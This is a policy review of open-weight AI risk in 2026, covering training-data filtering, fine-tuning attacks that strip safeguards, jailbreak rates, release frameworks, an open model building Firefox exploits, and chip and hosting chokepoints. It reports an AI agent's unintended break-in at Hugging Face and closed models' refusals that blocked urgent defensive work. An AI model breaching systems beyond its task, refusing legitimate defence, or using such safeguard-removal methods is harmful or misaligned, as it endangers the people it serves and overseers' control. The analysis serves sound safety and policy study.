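Removing a model's refusals doesn't give an attacker knowledge that the model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some on a full set of general text and others on the same set without documents on potentially weapons-relevant biology.

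The researchers made a list of telltale terms from 24,453 biology documents. They added any document with fewer than two of these terms directly to the training set. This check took little computing power and cleared more than 90% of the text. In the strictest version, they dropped all the rest, about 8% of the documents. In another, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

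O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with an existing set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons. The questions were flawed because always picking the longest of the four answers would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also made a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

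The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on the missing biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas defences added after training had failed more than ten times sooner. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the biology knowledge either. The same training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal calculations on dangerous subjects.

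Filtering had a different weakness. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and gave the models a scientific summary containing the answer to each. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology they had never learned. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the researchers combined the two defences.

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
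| Further training on biology text | Resists | Fails | Resists |
| A passage with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Further training and a passage | Fails | Fails | Fails |

An attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model much, because they could read it themselves. But experts search better than beginners, and a model that already knows the subject may also be better at finding and combining sources. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

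An attack of 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Good training text may be a bigger obstacle, because the dataset and questions behind these experiments cost more than $200,000 to produce. Nobody knows how much an attacker would have to spend on text that taught real weapons skills rather than related science.

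It is also unclear whether the result carries over to leading models. The models in the experiment were small, had not been trained to hold conversations, and did worse than other open models of their size. OpenAI had less success when it filtered harmful biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology text OpenAI had not reduced in this way, and the two did about equally well in biology. This may be because a large model can learn a subject from half the text almost as well as from all of it.

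The *Singapore Consensus* by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describes careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove. Filtering protects the public only if other developers do it too, because an attacker can ignore a filtered model if an equally capable unfiltered one is available.

### Whether filtering could work for hacking

Casper and colleagues list whether an openly released model can be kept safe as an open question, and there are good reasons to doubt that it can. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Filtering has done poorly against general tendencies, such as writing offensive text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. Some models trained without toxic text were even easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data.

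Hacking seems to fall between the two. A developer could remove guides to particular attacks. But a model also needs to understand how programs work, spot mistakes in them and persist through a long series of steps, all of which it learns from ordinary programming. Gpt-oss's failures in OpenAI's test fit this view, since they came mostly from general weaknesses that any developer of a useful programming assistant would want to fix.

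The weakness O'Brien and colleagues found when passages were supplied in the prompt would probably also matter more here. An attacker can often give the model the program they want to break into, so the prompt contains much of the necessary information.

Developers could also store a sensitive ability in a separate part of the model during training and leave that part out of the public release. Researchers have demonstrated this only on a small scale, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. For hacking, they would still have to separate the harmful skills from the useful ones.

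### What happens to a model after release

New methods can make a model more capable after its release, so a developer that publishes weights has to consider what people will be able to do with them years later. In the s1 study, for example, training on 1,000 examples improved a released model's mathematical ability. Casper and colleagues call this unused potential a "capability overhang" and note that researchers understand it poorly for open models.

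The abilities of a developer's best model can change quickly. Vonk reports that on one set of 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored zero, its GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 6%. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only two months after it had published GLM-5.2. If outsiders could add the same ability to GLM-5.2 by training its published weights further, a test at GLM-5.2's release would not have detected it.

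The result of even a worst-case test depends on who runs it. OpenAI's hacking-specific training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that more varied data or better tools might have improved it more. A safety margin based on one team's best attempt could therefore be too small.

Later improvements also spread as users share modified versions of a public model, which is the AI equivalent of secondary spread. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* divides possible attackers into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources similar to a developer's. One group can use another's work. For example, a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and share the result, which an ordinary user then only needs to download.

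Casper and colleagues report that people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A small minority of users is enough to keep producing unsafe models. For example, at an invented rate of one new unsafe version per million downloads, gpt-oss-120b's 3 million monthly downloads would lead to three every month.

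The original developer has little influence over modified versions of an open model. People who upload them often leave out the original's restrictions on use, and a fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Researchers can sometimes trace a harmful version to its original model by examining the weights or looking for a watermark the developer hid in them. A determined person can defeat both methods, and neither stops anyone from using a copy.

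### What release frameworks ask of developers

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, is the most detailed attempt in 2026 to write release rules that address these problems. Its recommendations start before training, when developers should filter out dangerous material and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without safeguards. This added danger tends to grow with the size of the model.

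Before release, developers should let auditors examine the weights and try to make the model as harmful as possible, by fine-tuning and by other kinds of modification. They should also compare it with what is already available, in line with the idea of marginal risk. The results place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions without safeguards | Publish the weights and watch for problems |
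| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures | Release in stages, or limit access to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release |

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply to open weights. Releasing a model in stages gives defenders time to prepare and lets the developer stop if something goes wrong. But once the last stage makes the weights public, the developer can no longer limit access, so the risk has to be acceptable without those limits.

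Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and let selected security partners evaluate the model first. This gave the partners some time, but Anthropic's results suggest that the released model's safeguards were still weak. Two weeks is also short compared with open models' recent lag of four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking.

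The framework also recommends that developers periodically review the combined effect of many releases, because comparing each new model with existing ones can make it look harmless. If each of ten successive releases is 5% more capable than the one before (another invented figure), the last is 63% more capable than the starting point (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Wallace and colleagues had warned of the same problem and wanted developers to consider the total risk as well as the risk each release adds.

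Developers can ignore these recommendations, but European Union rules require providers of the riskiest open models to test them and report serious incidents. Someone who changes a model enough can become its legal provider and take on those duties. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open models so far.

Chinese companies, which make most of the leading open models, have rarely published safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch. The count includes older, much weaker models, and companies may have run tests without publishing them. But outsiders can't check a private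 test, and nobody can reverse an open release if the test missed something.

### Closed models that customers can retrain

Supporters of open release reply that closed models share part of this weakness. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model online, and researchers have used such services to remove safeguards, including in the $0.20 experiment that Gomes cites. The company can inspect the training data, but attackers can disguise harmful examples as harmless ones. Customers can also get past refusals without fine-tuning. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work for many dangerous requests) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

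A developer that keeps its model closed can still limit how many times an attacker can try. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that skilled attackers bypassed safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 6.7%. An attacker whose account the developer closed after three attempts would then succeed 19% of the time, while one who could make 50 attempts would succeed 97% of the time. Attackers can open new accounts, as distillers do, but this takes time and money and gives the developer more chances to notice them.

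The company can also fix a jailbreak for every customer at once, and it can shut down its fine-tuning service if customers misuse it. It can even make use of the main weakness of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a closed model without dangerous biology, then connect it to a restricted library only for customers it trusts. A verified virologist would get full answers, but anyone else who jailbroke the model would find that it had never learned the subject.

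## What harm followed when strong hacking ability reached open models?

By the end of August 2026, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a model about as good at building software attacks as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced less than five months earlier. As of early October, nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Later in October, critical flaws in widely used software led governments and companies to take services offline. People found at least some of those flaws with AI's help, but those who named their tools had used closed models.

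### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to selected organisations |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| July | An AI agent breaks into Hugging Face |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 and holds back the weights for two weeks |
| 29 September | Anthropic warns that GLM-5.3 gives attackers much more capability |
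| 20–22 October | Critical flaws in PHP and GitLab become public |
| 29 October | Epoch AI publishes its test of GLM-5.3 against Firefox |

In April, Anthropic wrote that similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and that the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model (quoted in Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos.

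Anthropic restricted access to the model to give defenders a head start. Trusted organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

GLM-5.2 caused alarm even though it was weaker than Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies had found that it matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. ThreatCluster's *Open-Weight AI Model GLM-5.2 Sparks Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) reported that users of Russian-language hacker forums were sharing ways around its safeguards within days. The same month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026),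 in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep such abilities from malicious users.

GLM-5.3 is a better test of the April predictions. Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained it to find flaws. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference small enough to be chance. According to Anthropic, several developers published versions with the refusals removed within days (Blanco, 2026). The first part of Anthropic's prediction, that the ability would spread quickly, had therefore come true.

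### Epoch AI's Firefox test

Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, publishes security fixes in its source code before the updated browser reaches users. The time in between is called the *patch gap*. An attacker who recognises a fix during the gap learns of a flaw that users' browsers still have.

Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this. The researchers gave the model a version of Firefox, simple tools and only the information public when that version came out. The goal was a web page that would copy a file from any visitor's computer. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that the model worked without human help after an initial instruction. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October.

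Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, put the total spending on Firefox at more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. That averages more than $16,000 for each of six versions. The $1,000 figure is the better estimate for someone who already has a working setup, while a beginner might spend closer to $16,000.

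The model had up to 48 hours per attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix is public for seven days before users get it, an attacker who needs two days has five days left to use the flaw. If the gap were one day, an attacker who matched the model's fastest success would have only 12 hours. In both cases, people who install updates late stay exposed for longer.

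The same approach failed against Chrome, although Epoch AI spent around another $100,000 on it. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. The Firefox result may be harder to repeat now, because the attacks on the most recent versions relied partly on an unpublished flaw that Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it.

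Neither Z.ai nor any other company that ran the model for Epoch AI blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but a criminal could have described it the same way.

A working attack is only one part of a break-in. Lambert notes that a hacker would still have to set up the malicious page and get people to visit it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study of attacks on publicly known flaws, adds that attackers have to find targets and avoid detection. But it also notes that building the attack used to be the step most limited by a shortage of experts. In that study, Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. GLM-5.3 succeeded six times out of six, but it could choose among all the fixes available for each version, so this doesn't show that it is the better model.

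The Firefox test therefore shows that an open model can do skilled work whose scarcity used to protect users. It doesn't show how many attackers will use open models this way, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether these models will help attackers more than defenders overall. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI expects more attacks of this kind. Mantell and Stewart also note that phones and routers have patch gaps too.

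### The October disclosures

*Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight cases from roughly one week in October. The most serious involved two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The flaws could let an outsider run commands on a server, and by one estimate they affected more than 70% of the internet.

Two security teams found the PHP flaws independently. One was from Calif, a Californian company working in an OpenAI programme to fix widely used software, and the other was from Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google. Silcock reports that they used two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

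A 2024 audit had already found one of the two flaws. The PHP developers didn't fix it because they had more urgent problems and couldn't agree on a solution, and because nobody could work out how to use it in a real attack. AI has made such old reports more dangerous, since a model may now be able to develop an attack from a vague description of a weakness.

News of the flaws leaked, so the developers released the fix a day early, on 21 October, but attackers had already started using the flaws. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, blamed Calif for leaking a video of the attack and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours too early.

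The British government took 32 services offline. Dowling (2026) writes in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* that most of these shutdowns were precautions while staff installed the fix, not responses to confirmed break-ins. The public still lost access to the services, but the number taken offline would greatly overstate the number that attackers had entered.

Silcock also mentions critics who thought the danger was overblown. AI models often produce "attacks" that work only under unrealistic conditions, such as on a server that already runs code the attacker uploaded. This is a good reason to distrust raw counts of AI-generated reports, but it doesn't explain the attacks that people observed before the PHP fix came out.

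In the same week, GitLab, which organisations use to store and manage code, disclosed a flaw with the highest possible severity score. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) reports that the flaw affected versions from the previous 12 years. Someone then tried to use it against Alpine Linux, a free operating system. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the project rebuilt its GitLab server and found that updating GitLab had not been enough, because the flaw was still present in its copy of the programming language Ruby.

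### What explains October

The best explanation for the PHP disclosures is that defenders found the flaws with closed AI models, since both teams named their tools. The age of the flaws also fits this explanation. A 12-year-old flaw may come to light in a particular week because more people are looking with better tools, but not because it has become more common. A wave of disclosures can therefore mean that software is getting safer, provided people install the fixes before attackers use the flaws.

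The attacks are harder to explain. Attackers were already exploiting new flaws quickly before GLM-5.3's weights became public, so their speed after its release, which makes some people suspect open models, may have another cause. *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 20 August, about a week before the weights became public, that attackers were using a GitLab flaw. In September, they exploited another one day after its disclosure, according to *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026).

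GLM-5.3's weights therefore can't explain the August attacks. GLM-5.2 could have contributed, since it was already public and had refused none of the American government's tasks that involved building attacks from known flaws. A closed model or a skilled person working without AI could also have contributed. In the PHP case, leaked information may have saved attackers much of the work, whatever tools they had.

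Blanco reports that Lambert argued in an earlier post, from 6 October, that public information linked most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, had expected attackers to avoid closed models because the companies that run them watch for misuse and block it.

Both could be right, because monitoring also affects which attacks become public. Suppose attackers use closed models in 100 attacks and open models in another 100. If companies detect and report 30% of the first group, and investigators identify an open model in 2% of the second, the public record will contain 30 attacks with closed models and 2 with open ones. These rates are invented, but the real ones probably differ in the same direction, since nobody monitors what people do with a model on their own computers.

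Records of known attacks therefore can't show that criminals prefer closed models. Investigators could learn more from computers seized from attackers, which might contain a model's weights or the instructions given to it. Security companies have already documented attackers using AI to write malware. Saxe cites examples from CrowdStrike and Google in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, and expects open models to make it easier to find unknown flaws and run long scams with little human effort.

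### Did open models help defenders?

The break-in at Hugging Face in July is the best-known case in which an open model helped the defence. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) identifies the attacker as an AI agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from DeepLearning.AI, describes the attack as unintended by the people using the model. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 for its defence because the safeguards of other closed models could not distinguish defence from attack.

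Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reported that Papadatos, of SaferAI, called that overstated. One successful response at a company full of AI specialists is weak evidence of how a hospital or a town council would manage.

The case does show that refusals can harm people who are under attack and need help immediately. Open release is one remedy. A company could also approve defenders in advance and relax the safeguards for them, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Such a program would have to include far more than the largest companies to help everyone who might be attacked, and small teams may not apply until they are already under attack.

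Baptista and Chen report that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, rather than only a few closed-model companies and their chosen partners. Saxe argues that such tools could favour defenders because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. Saxe adds that skilled attackers may have less to gain from AI because they could already get into almost any organisation.

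So far, the largest documented benefits have come from closed models. Project Glasswing alone found more than 10,000 flaws, and no comparable count exists for open models. Part of the difference may be that small teams, unlike Anthropic, don't publish totals.

The Hugging Face attack also counts against the idea that keeping a model closed keeps it under control. In *Lessons from the hacks*, Lambert (2026) linked a run of attacks that summer to frontier models still in development, and criticised the incentives for companies to keep growing so fast. A reader of Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, replied that weak security at AI companies was also an argument against very capable open models. Companies can be required to isolate their agents from the internet, but people who download a model can run it with almost no such protection.

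### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

In the 6 October post, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. Lambert expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability, and its weights had been public for over a month with little visible change. Lambert therefore thought predictions of crippling damage from current open models were likely to be wrong.

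Two weeks later the PHP and GitLab flaws became public, and critics of the post returned to it. On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a costly change in how the whole industry maintains software. Lambert also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without calling it a catastrophe, and distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing. By then, the disruption had mostly affected organisations that run large digital products.

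Some critics objected that AI safety researchers had never predicted a true disaster. Lambert cited the April statements in reply, and Wiblin's, at least, supports Lambert's reply. Anthropic was more cautious, saying only that the consequences could be severe.

A bigger problem with using GLM-5.3 to judge what an open Mythos would have done in April is that defenders had more than four months between the two releases. Anthropic's partners spent that time using Mythos Preview to find flaws. If Anthropic had published the weights on 7 April, attackers and defenders would have started on the same day. A quiet September therefore fits both Lambert's view that the danger was exaggerated and Anthropic's view that the head start worked.

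How much that head start protected people depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws had been fixed by late August. jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that AI can now find and repair flaws faster than people can, and that the hard part is getting the repairs installed. The essay, published after Z.ai released a cheaper version, GLM-5.3-flash, warns that defenders are running out of time. Alpine Linux's half-finished repair shows how repairs can go wrong even when a project acts quickly.

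Just over five weeks is also a short time to look for harm, and Lambert conceded that the real answer would take years. Blanco notes that an attack may happen without anyone linking it to a particular model. Victims can also take a while to understand what happened to them. Fireworks AI, for example, took a month to report that intruders had reached customers' models.

The evidence counts against the strongest prediction, that an open model at this level could quickly let ordinary criminals cripple essential services. If it could, some would probably have done so by the end of October, and such failures would be hard to hide. The evidence against a gradual rise in theft, fraud and spying is much weaker. Even the largest reported theft is hard to interpret. In late October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after hackers were suspected of stealing billions of dollars,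 but as Lambert points out, the industry has had huge thefts for years.

### Why biology could turn out differently

Lambert has treated the cyber and biological risks of open models differently since the spring. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* contrasts the concrete risk to computer systems that people already depend on with earlier warnings about open models, which often involved more hypothetical risks such as biological weapons. The evidence from 2026 is about the risk to computer systems.

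Software is unusually easy to repair. The PHP developers released their fix a day after announcing it, and a website owner can install it in minutes. The quick fix limited how long attackers could use the flaws, even though the disclosure was rushed and information leaked. Biological threats can't be fixed that fast, which is why Amodei worries about them most.

Hacking models also produce findings that defenders can use directly. Mozilla, for example, can repair a flaw that a model finds in Firefox. By contrast, using a model to help make a virus more dangerous doesn't produce a treatment for it, although related models may help researchers develop one.

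A period without attacks is much less informative in biology because serious biological attacks are rare. Suppose they normally occurred once every 20 years on average (an invented rate), and open models made them more frequent. If attacks arrive independently at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance of a year without one is e^(−*r*).

| Effect of open models | Attacks per year | Chance of a year with none |
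|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.05 | 95% |
| Twice as many | 0.10 | 90% |
| Ten times as many | 0.50 | 61% |

Even a tenfold increase would usually go unnoticed in the first year, but an increase in break-ins would be easier to detect. If a country normally had 200 serious break-ins a year and open models doubled the rate, it would have about 67 in two months instead of 33, and anyone who kept a reliable count would notice.

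Researchers also can't replace the missing experience with a test like Epoch AI's, in which the model actually copied a file from an isolated computer. A complete equivalent in biology would mean making a dangerous organism, so researchers use written questions and laboratory exercises, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. These tests can show that a model knows more than an expert about one step, but a person who follows its advice may still fail at another. Such practical difficulties may make an attack less likely than the test scores suggest, but a single success could do far more damage than a break-in that someone can stop with an update.

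## Can chips, hosting services and physical supplies serve as chokepoints?

Chip controls can probably delay the spread of a dangerous capability by months, and checks by hosting services can do so for people who can't run a large model themselves. Screening orders for synthetic DNA still works after a model is public, but it protects only against biological attacks.

| Chokepoint | Who controls it | What it can slow |
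|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The US government, chipmakers and large cloud companies | Independent development, the training of distilled copies, and large-scale use of any model |
| Hosting services | Download sites and companies that run open models for customers | Use of released and fine-tuned models by people without their own servers |
| Synthetic DNA | DNA suppliers and the makers of benchtop DNA machines | Biological attacks, whichever pathway the capability took |

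### Where the chips are

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A developer needs thousands of these chips to train a leading model, and more to run it for customers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself.

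According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the AI chips it counted at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled ones. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71%. China's own chip industry can't fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips.

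A rough calculation shows how much delay such a gap could cause. Suppose better training methods cut the computation needed for a given ability sixfold a year. Suppose also that each country's largest training runs grow 2.5-fold a year, which is how fast Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report that additions of computing capacity have grown since 2024. Together, these make each country's largest runs 15 times as effective every year (6 × 2.5). If one country has 7.2 times as many chips as the other (72% ÷ 10%), and the size of its runs is in proportion, the other reaches its present level after:

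years = ln(7.2) ÷ ln(15) ≈ 0.73

That is about nine months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, but the similarity may be partly luck, because no company trains a model on a whole country's chips, and distillation and published research shorten the delay. The calculation is more useful for comparing policies. Halving China's supply of chips would add about three months to the delay (ln 2 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.26 years), whatever the initial gap.

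Chips also limit how much a group can do with a model it already has. A government that steals or downloads a model's weights can run only about a tenth as many copies if it has a tenth of the chips. This limit matters to a state that wants to search thousands of programs for flaws at the same time, but it matters little to a criminal who wants a single attack on Firefox, which cost about $1,000 in computing in Epoch's test.

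### How efficiency wears a threshold down

Some rules apply only to training runs above a fixed number of operations. As methods improve, training a model to the same capability takes fewer operations. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect. The table shows this effect for a capability that initially takes a run of 10²⁶ operations. The chip counts are based on a 100-day run on Nvidia H100s, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

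| Years later | Operations needed if methods improve sixfold a year | Chips needed | Operations needed if methods improve 2.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |

The sixfold rate is an assumption. The slower rate comes from the estimate Kembery cites, in which efficiency doubles every 8.4 months. At either rate, a rule with a threshold just below 10²⁶ would cover the first model with the capability and miss an equally capable model a year later.

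A government could lower the threshold every year to keep up. At the sixfold rate, it would be checking runs that use 800 chips by the second year and 130 by the third, which many more organisations can afford. This supports Toner's view that chip controls are better suited to limiting who builds the most capable models than to keeping a particular capability rare.

### How chips get through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that, through 2025, smugglers moved chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s. That is roughly a third of all the computing power in China and comparable to what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

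The researchers reached this figure in two ways. The first method started with criminal charges and press investigations, which together alleged that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been diverted. The researchers then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived, and undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, though the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each sold, and gave about 700,000. The combined estimate has a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million, so smuggling could be a minor source of China's computing power or the largest one.

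Trade records support the same conclusion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

If a third of China's computing power is smuggled, ending all smuggling would widen the gap in chips by half. Under the earlier assumptions, that would add less than two months to the delay (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 0.15 years). Enforcement against small groups also gets harder as the number of chips they need falls. One grey-market seller described a single order of 2,000 chips. According to the table above, 2,000 chips would be too few to train the model at first but more than enough two years later.

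Chinese companies could also use advanced chips without importing them, because earlier rules generally let them rent time on Nvidia chips in other countries. Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves this out. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, published a rule on such remote access. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that chip exporters and data centres must now check whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls their customers. Exporters also need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk of diversion.

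The rule applies to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from embargoed countries, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). A limit based on volume has the same weakness as a fixed training threshold, because a rental too small to be covered this year may be enough to train a dangerous model two years from now.

Some chips reached Chinese developers because the rules came late or because officials allowed the sales. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that Huawei stockpiled restricted parts before controls took effect and that DeepSeek trained leading models on chips it had bought legally. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also made more than three million advanced chip dies (the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits) for Chinese companies, sometimes in breach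 of American rules.

Policy has also changed direction within a single year. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China with case-by-case review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of the agency later pressed staff to approve sales faster. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Nvidia said on 17 November, days after Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive, that it would stop selling the H200 in China. When few parties control a chokepoint, they can reopen it as quickly as they can close it.

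### What hosts can do once copies exist

Chip controls aimed at China don't stop anyone from running Chinese models on American chips outside China. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's lead in chips and cloud services helps those models spread. The companies that run the data centres are therefore another possible chokepoint.

Chips and hosting services offer some leverage because large open models are free to download but expensive to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives hardware prices for two leading open models of early 2025. DeepSeek V3 needed eight Nvidia H200 chips, which cost at least $256,000 excluding servers. Llama 3.1 405B needed up to twelve H100s, which cost about $300,000. DeepSeek's own service charged $1.10 per million output tokens, so a customer could buy about 233 billion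 tokens for the price of the eight H200s, and most people who want to use such a model therefore have good reason to pay a host.

A host that runs the model for its customers can monitor and block them, as the developer of a closed model can. But a customer can instead rent chips and install the model on them. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, eight H200s cost $24 an hour, or about $1,150 for 48 hours. The cloud company knows who is paying but doesn't normally read what the customer asks the model. It could check customers' identities, but it would find misuse only if it also inspected their work, and hospitals and banks would have good reason to refuse such inspections.

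Download sites can remove a model, but people who already have it can upload it elsewhere. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes how people can download a model once, change it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. To keep a model off its servers, a site has to recognise all these versions as well as the original.

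Removing a model from a hosting site would achieve the most if done early. If a site takes a model down after 1,500 downloads, as happened with GPT-4chan, few people have a copy and some may never share it. A leading open model can have millions of downloads a month, so by the time someone discovers a dangerous ability, removal mainly inconveniences people who don't yet have a copy.

Customer checks could delay people who can't afford to rent servers and don't know how to set them up, until a smaller model with the same ability runs on a home computer. In Epoch's 2025 figures, models that fit on a gaming graphics card matched large open models after three to nine months. A group with a few thousand dollars and some technical skill would hardly be delayed.

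These estimates assume that all the important hosts take part. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Trump administration considered an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would not bind foreign hosts or the Chinese developers' own services, so attackers could switch to those. It could also take Chinese models away from defenders such as Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 during the July break-in.

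Developers can also influence hosts through licence terms. The licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with its developer, Moonshot. Moonshot's reason appears to be commercial, but a developer could use a similar clause to require hosts to check their customers, though this would work only with hosts that respect the licence.

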